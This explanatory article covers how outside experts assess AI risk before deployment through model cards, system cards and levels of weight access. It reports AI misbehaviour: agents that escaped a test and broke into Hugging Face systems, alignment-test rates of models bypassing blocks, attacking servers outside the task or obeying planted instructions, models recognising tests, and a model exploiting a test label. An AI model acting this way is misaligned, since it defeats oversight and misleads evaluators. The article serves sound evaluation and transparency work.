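# Model cards, system cards and selective release of model weights: how outside experts can assess AI risk before deployment

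## Deployment decisions and what outside experts need to judge them

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Its developer, usually a company, decides when to put it into use and on what terms, which risk researchers call the deployment decision. For the most capable general-purpose models, this decision affects many people besides the developer and its customers, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help a thief as well as the bank. Yet the developer makes the decision itself and holds most of the evidence others would need to criticise it.

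Developers publish some of the evidence that outside experts need in model cards and system cards. A model card is a structured document on one trained model, with its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card covers the model as people will use it, including its risks, the protective measures around it and usually the reasons for release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes publishing pre-release test results in one or the other as common practice. Outsiders can also test a model themselves if they have access to it. Sometimes a developer releases the model's weights, either to a few people or to everyone.

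### What the developer decides

Suppose a company has trained a chatbot that writes and repairs software. It has to decide which version to deploy, who may use it, which safeguards to add, and whether anyone outside the company may have a copy of the model.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. The company might train the chatbot to refuse requests for help breaking into computers, add a filter that screens questions and answers, and watch customers' accounts for suspicious patterns. Only the trained refusal is part of the model, while the filter and the monitoring run separately on the company's servers.

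A copy of a model is a copy of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filter or monitoring, and can change it by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the training data and code stay private.

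Developers therefore have more options than "open" or "closed". Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, split the choice into who gets access, to which parts of the model or information about it, and what they may do with those parts. For instance, a company could let university researchers fine-tune the chatbot through a controlled connection but only let the public talk to it.

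### Levels of authorisation

A model's level of authorisation is how widely its developer has cleared it for use. There is no agreed scale, but the usual steps have a rough order.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, and software they run | It can switch the model off, retrain it or restrict it |
| Selected testers | A few outside evaluators | It can end their access, add safeguards, or delay or cancel the release |
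| Approved organisations | Customers whose identity or purpose the developer has checked | It can suspend an organisation, narrow the terms or withdraw the model |
| Public product or programming interface | Anyone who opens an account, or in some products anyone at all | It can limit or block users, update the safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies |

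Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The paper points out that an internal system may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. The most advanced systems often go into internal use first, yet *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that far less is known about how companies decide to deploy systems internally than about their public releases.

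The next level, selected testers, includes government bodies. Since May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all had agreements to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before public release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by that month. At the level after that, approved organisations, such as a hospital or a security firm, get capabilities that the public does not. Developers often call this trusted access.

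A public product or a programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to the model, may have millions of users, but the model still runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), this control lets the provider monitor requests, cap their number, authenticate users and block them at any time. The provider can stop further answers, though it cannot take back those it has already delivered.

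Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer can no longer reliably withdraw it. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the model, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find another copy. The developer also can't make anyone install a repaired version. Releasing the weights is therefore the only one of the five steps that can't be reversed. Theft could also put the weights beyond the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

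The table ranks levels by breadth of use and by how much control the developer keeps, not by danger. A very strong model that is never released may do more damage than a weak model with public weights. Kembery and colleagues warn against assuming that each step along a "spectrum of access" adds a fixed amount of risk or benefit.

Several other scales measure different things. Bengio and colleagues set out seven options, from fully closed to fully open, based on what the developer shares. Companies' safety frameworks grade models by how dangerous they are: OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" capability, Anthropic has numbered AI Safety Levels, and Nvidia scores model risk from 1 to 5. Some of these grades directly determine whether a model can be released. Under the Meta framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company may release a model at "moderate" risk with suitable protections,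 but not one at "high" risk, and must stop development at "critical" risk. Other grades require stronger safeguards but don't determine how widely a model may be released. An outsider who reads that one company's model is at level 3 and another's is "High" therefore cannot tell which is cleared for wider use.

The word "authorisation" is ambiguous. *Authorization*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, includes two relevant meanings. One is granting access to a particular user. The other is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, to other people and to the nation. AI companies do both, but may do one without the other. For example, a company may approve a hospital as a user of its chatbot without having cleared the chatbot for general release. In AI, the person who accepts the risk on everyone's behalf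 generally works for the developer.

### Four questions for an outside expert

An expert who wants to judge the decision first needs to know what the model can do at its best. Testers usually measure this with an evaluation, a systematic test of a model's performance or behaviour. Suppose they give the chatbot 20 practice servers, each with a hidden flaw, and it breaks into four. They then write better instructions, connect it to network-scanning tools and allow ten attempts per server, and it breaks into 13. The model is the same, but the testers have improved the elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance. If the company had stopped after the first run, it would have reported in good faith that the chatbot was much less dangerous.

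What a test can show depends on the tester's access as well as effort. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. If the chatbot does not attack the other seven servers, this tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the ability or has learned to refuse. White-box access lets a tester inspect the weights and the model's internal activity, and often train the model further, so the tester can train the refusals away and repeat the count. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the safeguards on a public product can hide the full extent of what a model can do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result. A developer can partly make up for limited access without handing over the weights, either by supplying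 a version that does not refuse or by letting testers read the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a failure.

If a model's weights will be public, an assessment of its full capabilities has to include what it can do after other people retrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this kind of test, in which the model is deliberately retrained for harm, among its priorities for work before a model's release.

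The expert also needs to know what the model tends to do, not just what it can do. For example, a chatbot asked to repair one server might break into the neighbouring one because that is quicker. Such tendencies are hard to test because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, as Bengio and colleagues report. Good conduct may therefore only show that the model recognised the test, though bad conduct in a realistic test is still a reason for concern. The Singapore priorities also include evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which suggests the problem is not yet solved.

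The third question is whether the safeguards hold, which testers can easily confuse with the first. If the public version of the chatbot breaks into no servers, it may lack the skill, or the filter may have caught every request. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that laboratories also give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. Testers can measure the skill on such a version and the protection on the full product. Whether the safeguards hold also depends on the level of authorisation. An attacker has to get past the refusals, the filter and the account monitoring in the public product, but only the refusals in a downloaded copy, where fine-tuning can remove them.

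Outside experts also need to judge whether the evidence supports the decision. The measured result was 13 servers out of 20, but whether that is too many for a public release depends on how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such judgements before release. Developers set their own thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues show that developers apply them unevenly. Some stop a release when a threshold is reached, while others add stronger protections. Many include no safety margin for the chance that their tests missed something. Developers usually do not state how several separate risks should be combined into one verdict.

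A developer may also argue from marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a rival's chatbot can already break into 12 servers, releasing one that can break into 13 seems to add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release. But if every company uses it in turn, the number of servers that chatbots can break into can rise from four to 20 without any one decision looking reckless. Bengio and colleagues warn that risk can accumulate in this way.

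A safety case can open the reasoning behind a deployment decision to inspection. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Other industries have long used safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well they transfer to AI, because they work best for mature technology with well-understood hazards and cannot rule out a hazard nobody has thought of. Still, unlike a test score alone, a safety case gives critics specific premises to challenge.

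### Three sources of evidence

No single source is enough to answer all four questions. The developer's own account covers the most, because only the company knows what went into the training data, which internal tests it ran, how its filters work and why it decided as it did. But readers see only what the company chose to include, and they can check very little of it from the document alone.

Tests run by outsiders are independent in a way that the company's own account is not, and they can reveal dangers the company missed or overstated. But the company usually controls the conditions of those tests. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on third-party assessment, notes that outsiders get access at the developer's discretion, and that this access is often black-box only. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training details, source code, logs and company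 documents rather than the model's internals. An expert judging whether the evidence supports the company's decision may need this material more than the weights.

Outside experts have the most freedom to study a model when they hold its weights. They can test the same version for months, retrain it and examine its internals, whereas a hosted model can change without notice. Large models are expensive to run, though small ones run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 in total, excluding the servers. Experts also cannot learn from the weights how the developer's filters perform, what its staff found in their own tests, or why they approved the release.

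When a developer publishes a model's weights for everyone, outside experts gain their best means of examining the model, but the release can no longer be reversed. What they learn can still inform the decision about the next model. To influence the current decision, they need the weights, or nearly equivalent access, before release, which requires the developer to choose a few recipients and trust them.

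### Description and permission

Saparning (2026) argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that model cards, audits and benchmark tests describe a system but don't settle the question that regulators and insurers need answered: "is this AI allowed to operate here, for this purpose, under these conditions?" The chatbot has no equivalent of an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Even if its card is complete and accurate, a hospital that wants it to maintain patient records must work out for itself whether its score on 20 servers is good enough.

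Saparning proposes to fill the gap with a deployment authorisation score. An assessor would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. The assessment would cover the model and its data, powers, human supervision, shutdown controls and intended use. A regulator would set thresholds for each country and field of use. By default, every score must reach its threshold, so excellent auditability cannot make up for poor control. A system that passes receives a digital certificate, which the authority can later revoke.

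The objection is correct about cards, but the proposal leaves much work to do. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, and the third-party score as the size of the impact. A rule that demands high scores would therefore make it easier for more dangerous systems to pass, though reversing both scales would easily fix this. A harder problem is that somebody must still choose the thresholds, which is the same judgement about acceptable risk that developers now make privately. The evidence behind each certificate would also come partly from model cards and system cards, so errors in those would lead to poor decisions about what to permit. And revoking a certificate may stop a hospital from using the chatbot, but it doesn't affect a copy of the weights on a private machine.

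Outside experts may learn that a model has passed government review and still not know what the review required. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asking which models it covered.

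## The model card of 2019

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with each trained model. The paper appeared online in October 2018 and was presented at a conference in January 2019, before the chatbots that model cards now accompany. Most commercial models at the time did one job, such as recognising faces or screening comments.

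Developers then had no standard way of describing how well a model worked, and people often found out about its errors only when they were affected by them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. The documentation, if there was any, gave very little information about performance or suitable uses, so a company buying one of these systems could hardly have learned about these errors from it.

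Mitchell and colleagues based model cards on practices in electronics and medicine. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets showing how a part performs under different conditions. Medical researchers began reporting results for separate groups after drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

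The main demand of "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) is that AI developers report how well a model works for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. A failed lawsuit from 1976 shows why the combinations matter. Emma DeGraffenreid and others argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges answered that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so counting women and Black people separately could not reveal that the company was turning Black women away.

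### Nine sections and a smile detector

The proposed card has nine sections. Mitchell and colleagues filled them in for a smile-detection model they trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos.

| Section | Contents of the smile detector's card |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network first trained to recognise faces |
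| Intended Use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotions |
| Factors | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but not tested |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with a margin of uncertainty for each |
| Evaluation Data | The part of CelebA set aside for testing |
| Training Data | The part of CelebA set aside for training |
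| Quantitative Analyses | The four error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical Considerations | The photos show public figures, and the card adds no new information about them |
| Caveats and Recommendations | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

The model gives each face a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a smile. Four rates are useful for measuring its two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model classifies as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. A user who sees only the model's predictions may care more about the false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" predictions that are wrong, or the false omission rate, the share of "not smiling" predictions that are wrong.

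At the 0.5 cut-off, all four overall error rates lie between 4% and 14%, but the rates differ between groups. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so when the model reports that an older man is smiling, it is often wrong. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate than women. A buyer who saw only the overall rates might wrongly conclude that the model works tolerably well for everyone.

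A made-up example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose the model reports 450 smiles among younger people and older women, and 27 of them (6%) are wrong. It also reports 40 smiles among older men, and 10 of them (25%) are wrong. The overall false discovery rate is 37 out of 490, or less than 8%. Older men have little effect on the average because there are so few of them in the test.

A buyer could use the model in an app that picks out cheerful holiday photos, a kind of use Mitchell and colleagues suggest, because it matters little there if an unsmiling older man is occasionally included. A shop that wants to measure how pleased its customers are would need a different model, because the people who labelled the photos judged the shape of the face, not how the person felt. A buyer with many older male users could train the model further on photos of older men, which the paper also recommends.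 Anyone serving the general public would have to test the model across skin types themselves, since CelebA has no labels for skin type.

But the breakdown does not explain the errors, because the false discovery rate depends partly on how often people in a group smile. If older men smile less in the test photos, a larger share of the model's "smiling" answers about them will be wrong, even if it classifies their faces as well as anyone else's.

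The paper's second example, a model that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why a card needs updating. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". By version 5 the developers had made the results much more even across groups, so a buyer relying on the old card would have misjudged the new model. The model's training data was proprietary. Under the proposal, a company that can't publish its data need only give basic details, such as how the data divides between groups.

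Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. They intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. The card was therefore mainly meant to help other people use the model properly after someone had decided to deploy it.

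### From one task to any task

The form suits a smile detector because the developer can say what the model is for, check each answer against a label, and list the kinds of people and photos it will be used on. Google's *Face Detection*, a card for another narrow model, breaks results down by the size of the face in the picture. The model finds between 91% and 94% of faces, depending on the type of photo, and does worst on close-ups. Readers can see how the results change with the cut-off and try the model on their own images. Someone building a camera for group photos can learn most of what they need from a card like this.

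A general-purpose model is much harder to fit into the form. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes two open-weight models that can search the web, write and run Python code, and work through long tasks. The developer can't list the uses of such a model in a few lines, because users keep inventing new ones. Many of its answers also have no correct label to check against. Two lawyers, for example, may disagree about whether it has summarised a contract well. Comparing results across groups also takes far more testing. Testing the smile detector on younger and older men and women takes four sets of results, while testing 50 tasks in 20 languages for the same four groups would take 4,000, each with enough examples to be reliable.

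A bigger difficulty is that the smile detector's card measures only mistakes. A chatbot that can break into servers is dangerous when it succeeds, so even a perfect breakdown of its mistakes would leave out the main risk. The 2019 form includes a section for describing risks and harms, called Ethical Considerations, but does not require tests for them. Developers of the most capable models now report tests of dangerous capabilities, usually in system cards.

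### How developers filled in their cards

Even for simpler models, many developers left out the parts that mattered most to the 2019 proposal. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the hosting site Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, the 32,111 that had a card accounted for about 90% of downloads.

The cards were uneven. The researchers identified each card's sections by keyword, so their figures show which sections were present but not how good they were.

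| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues could identify performance figures in only 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Those figures tended to be averages over a whole test set, a practice that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end. The usual Hugging Face format may have contributed to the reliance on averages. It had sections for training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and getting started, but no separate section for the groups across which performance might vary. Warnings against particular uses appeared in only 8% of the sections on use.

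Writing a fuller card does not take long. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. They found a moderate increase, so developers had something to gain from better documentation. But 40 minutes is only enough time to write down what is already known about a model. Testing a model on separate groups requires finding or labelling suitable data first, which probably helps explain why developers described their training much more often than their results.

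*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller study, covered 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics, the model's architecture and its computing requirements. Only about 60% stated which uses were out of scope, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its answers. The two studies chose their cards differently and used different methods, so the rise from 15% to over 90% for evaluation doesn't establish a trend. In both studies, developers were more likely to give technical details than to say where a model should not be used.

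Counting sections is also a poor way to judge whether their contents are adequate. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) notes that three other studies of what cards contain had not compared the cards with any AI ethics guidelines.

### A classifier card in 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, and this one is much closer to the smile detector than to a chatbot. Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method cannot find new ones. A classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, so that a person can review it.

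Until then, companies selling such classifiers had not published cards. François, Mitchell and colleagues had complained in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (April 2026) that safety engineers usually couldn't tell how a product worked. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material existed, so sellers felt little pressure to explain how theirs worked, and none wanted to be the first to publish imperfect results.

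OpenAI's card reports recall, the share of abuse images that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Raising the cut-off for flagging usually improves precision but lowers recall, so a platform must choose between missing more abuse and giving its reviewers more innocent images to check. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the card covers both photographs and AI-generated images, and gives results by age, race and sex. The classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

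The most worrying result is in the breakdown by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An average could easily have hidden this gap. If one image in ten were tagged as Black and the signal caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would still be about 85%.

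ROOST says the card explains that precision, the share of flags that are correct, is harder to carry over from one setting to another. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In a test set where half the images show abuse, about 99% of its flags will be correct. On a platform where one image in 1,000 shows abuse, a million uploads will produce 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% will be correct. The platform would therefore need many more reviewers than the test precision suggests, even though the classifier is the same.

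OpenAI also tested the classifier on images from its own services. Reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. Other platforms can't assume they will get the same figure. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the new tool would cut the number of images for review by 48% compared with OpenAI's existing system, while finding about as many abuse images. The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse, but this largely restates the same result, since the new tool finds a similar number of abuse images with about half as many flags. Neither comparison measures how much abuse both systems missed.

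Rodriguez and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the 2019 paper, welcome the card because it lets safety teams choose a cut-off and decide when to involve human reviewers. They think it will also show researchers and funders where improvement is most needed. Their praise is not entirely independent, because one co-author, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, a non-commercial toolmaker that worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to ROOST's review software. But they also call on OpenAI to investigate the racial gap and show that it has improved the results, and on the rest of the field to improve performance across age groups. They object to sorting images by US racial categories, because these do not measure physical appearance.

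No one can tell whether competing products do better, because their makers publish no cards. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases elsewhere, but these may not follow the same pattern, so each product needs its own test. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three filters for sexual and other unsuitable images. The filters made more errors on people with lighter skin and wrongly flagged women more often than men.

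One objection to publishing such results is that offenders could use them to avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should have several layers of protection so that they don't depend on any single one. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy alone, but a less convincing reason to publish every weakness before anyone has had time to repair it.

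Outsiders also have few ways to check OpenAI's figures. Approved organisations can use the classifier for free, but possessing the images needed for a proper test is a crime in most countries. A company has little reason to invent a result as unflattering as 61.3%, but readers still have to trust that the test was sound. François and colleagues propose that a trusted body, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers for testing without seeing the images, and would receive results in a standard form, broken down by type of image and group of children. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card also calls for shared, independent tests.

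## The system card at the frontier

OpenAI's abuse-image classifier does one job, and each platform that installs it supplies its own reviewers and rules. A chatbot usually reaches the public as a finished product, with filters, account checks and connections to other software that a card on the model alone would leave out. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, trace the system card to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Meta's first system card, from 2022, explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta later published 22 cards for the general public on the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, describing the signals each system uses and the settings a user can change.

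OpenAI gave the term its present meaning in March 2023, when it attached a system card to its technical report on GPT-4. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers out of the model. The card compared answers from an early version and the launch version to show what safety training had changed, and it described the dangers that remained. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it from the technical report, citing competition and safety. The company's system cards still describe testing in detail but disclose very little about training.

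### What a 2026 card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3, the day the company released the model. Astra can write software, operate a computer and work through long tasks on its own. The card compares it throughout with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship.

The training summary is only a few sentences long. OpenAI trained Astra on "diverse datasets", which it filtered partly to reduce personal information. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at a task, to teach Astra to write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers. The card does not identify the datasets or include their size or the computing power used.

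Capability tests take up far more space. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do all the engineering without human help. Astra passed OpenAI's threshold on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four current tests for Critical.

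Even a multiple-choice score needs interpretation. One of the biology tests has 60 questions about laboratory know-how and a threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.3%) and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, because a model that doesn't fully answer a question may still be able to. This raised the score to 54 out of 60 (90%), moving it from below the threshold to above it.

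OpenAI tested the model for misuse without its outer safeguards, using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks about cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training.

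The released product has further safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower model reads them and can block an answer. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts, and it gives vetted security workers wider access. When asked to write code proving that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% of requests in its standard form and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. A single capability score cannot describe both levels of access, so an expert judging the release has to assess each.

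The card also covers Astra's use inside OpenAI, because the company's framework requires safeguards on internal use of a model this strong. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks afterwards. It then began monitoring every internal task in which Astra uses tools, with staff on call to stop a task.

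Since that incident, OpenAI has put more effort into alignment tests, which measure whether a model keeps to the limits people set for it. Astra did better on these tests.

| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| An error message or a policy bars the way | Looking for another way through | 64% | 19% |
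| A hacking task is extremely hard or impossible | Attacking a server outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board carries improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Replays of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's staff | A serious breach, such as deleting data without asking | 0.135% | 0.063% |

These figures are less exact than they look. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Sol's failure rate as 48% on what appears to be the same hacking test, while a rerun on a slightly changed version gave 59.6%. The gap between the two models is so wide that this discrepancy hardly affects the comparison. A more serious problem is that Astra often recognised tests. In the replays of staff tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

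Five named outside organisations also contributed results. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with the model. Apollo found very little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was weak evidence either way because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

### How it differs from a model card

| | Model card | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One trained model | The model together with its safeguards, tools and terms of access |
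| Main readers | Developers and buyers choosing a model | Researchers, officials, journalists and customers judging a release |
| Typical evidence | Error rates, preferably for separate groups | Tests of dangerous capabilities, jailbreaks and the model's conduct |
| Purpose | To help someone use the model suitably | To explain why the developer considers the release acceptable |

Companies do not keep to this division when they title their documents. The directory in Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation* lists a system card for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model card for its gpt-oss-20b and a model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI used "model card" for gpt-oss because the weights are public and other people build the systems around the model. Google used the same term for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model runs on Google's servers with Google's own safeguards, just as OpenAI's hosted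 models run with OpenAI's safeguards. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" on its Copilot products, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat as system cards under another name. A reader looking for safety evidence therefore has to check a document's contents, whatever its title.

### Four companies' cards

| Company | Usual document | Where the weight falls | What can mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
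| Anthropic | System card | Tests required by its safety policy, attacks by testers, alignment | Two models may share one card |
| OpenAI | System card, or model card for open weights | Risk categories, safeguards, alignment, outside tests | OpenAI edits cards and adds other models after launch |
| Google | Model card | Evaluations, with policies and other safety material in separate documents | The card alone understates what Google has published |
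| Meta | System cards for Facebook and Instagram, model cards for its Llama models | User controls in the former, training and test scores in the latter | Meta's "system card" may be a guide for ordinary users |

Companies disclose different things. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, its 2024 open-weight family, gave the size of the training data, about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the number of processor-hours. The Astra card has neither figure, but it reports far more about the model's behavior. In Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 65 of roughly 150 pages were about alignment, and 26 of those covered tests that looked inside the model. Google reported its severe-risk tests of Gemini 3 Pro in a separate safety report, so a fair comparison has to include both that report and the card.

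Comparing scores directly is harder still. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) examines 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, and finds that companies often run different tests. Even when two companies report the same test, they may have used different tools, subsets of the questions or amounts of reasoning. If one model scores 80% with ten attempts at each task and another scores 70% with one attempt, the second may well be the stronger. The paper condenses the documents into something like Pokémon cards, which make the gaps in the evidence easier to see but can't fill them.

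Their collection, which included 22 cards, came to about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. The average across all 22 cards was below 21,700 words, so the model cards must be much shorter. OpenAI's longest is the Astra card, at 28,000 words according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the index that grew out of the project. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

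These page counts are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. The 319 pages cover two versions of a model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models. Google splits its material, which makes each document shorter without reducing the total. Length is also a poor guide to whether a card answers the important questions. The Astra card describes at length two biology tests that OpenAI is about to retire. In one of them, early versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". Knowing that the test was faulty is useful, but the card has only one sentence on who decided that the safeguards were good enough.

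### From a test result to a release

The most consequential claim in the Astra card is that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws and write working attacks for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

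OpenAI began with public tests. One uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated, because the model had probably read about old flaws in training. In one case Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another from memory and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded much more often than Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

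In a laboratory, company experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. These results are much better evidence than the 100% score, because Astra could not have achieved them by remembering old flaws.

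Readers must take OpenAI's word for several parts of this. The company withholds the names of both products and the details of the attacks because many machines may still be vulnerable. It also does not explain how success against two systems meets a standard that refers to "many". The outside evidence was mixed, as Irregular, a security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no success against fully hardened targets.

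OpenAI chose the higher rating anyway. Like the unflattering figures for its abuse-image classifier, the rating is more believable than a reassuring one would have been. But the choice is not entirely against OpenAI's interest, because "Critical" also advertises a very capable product.

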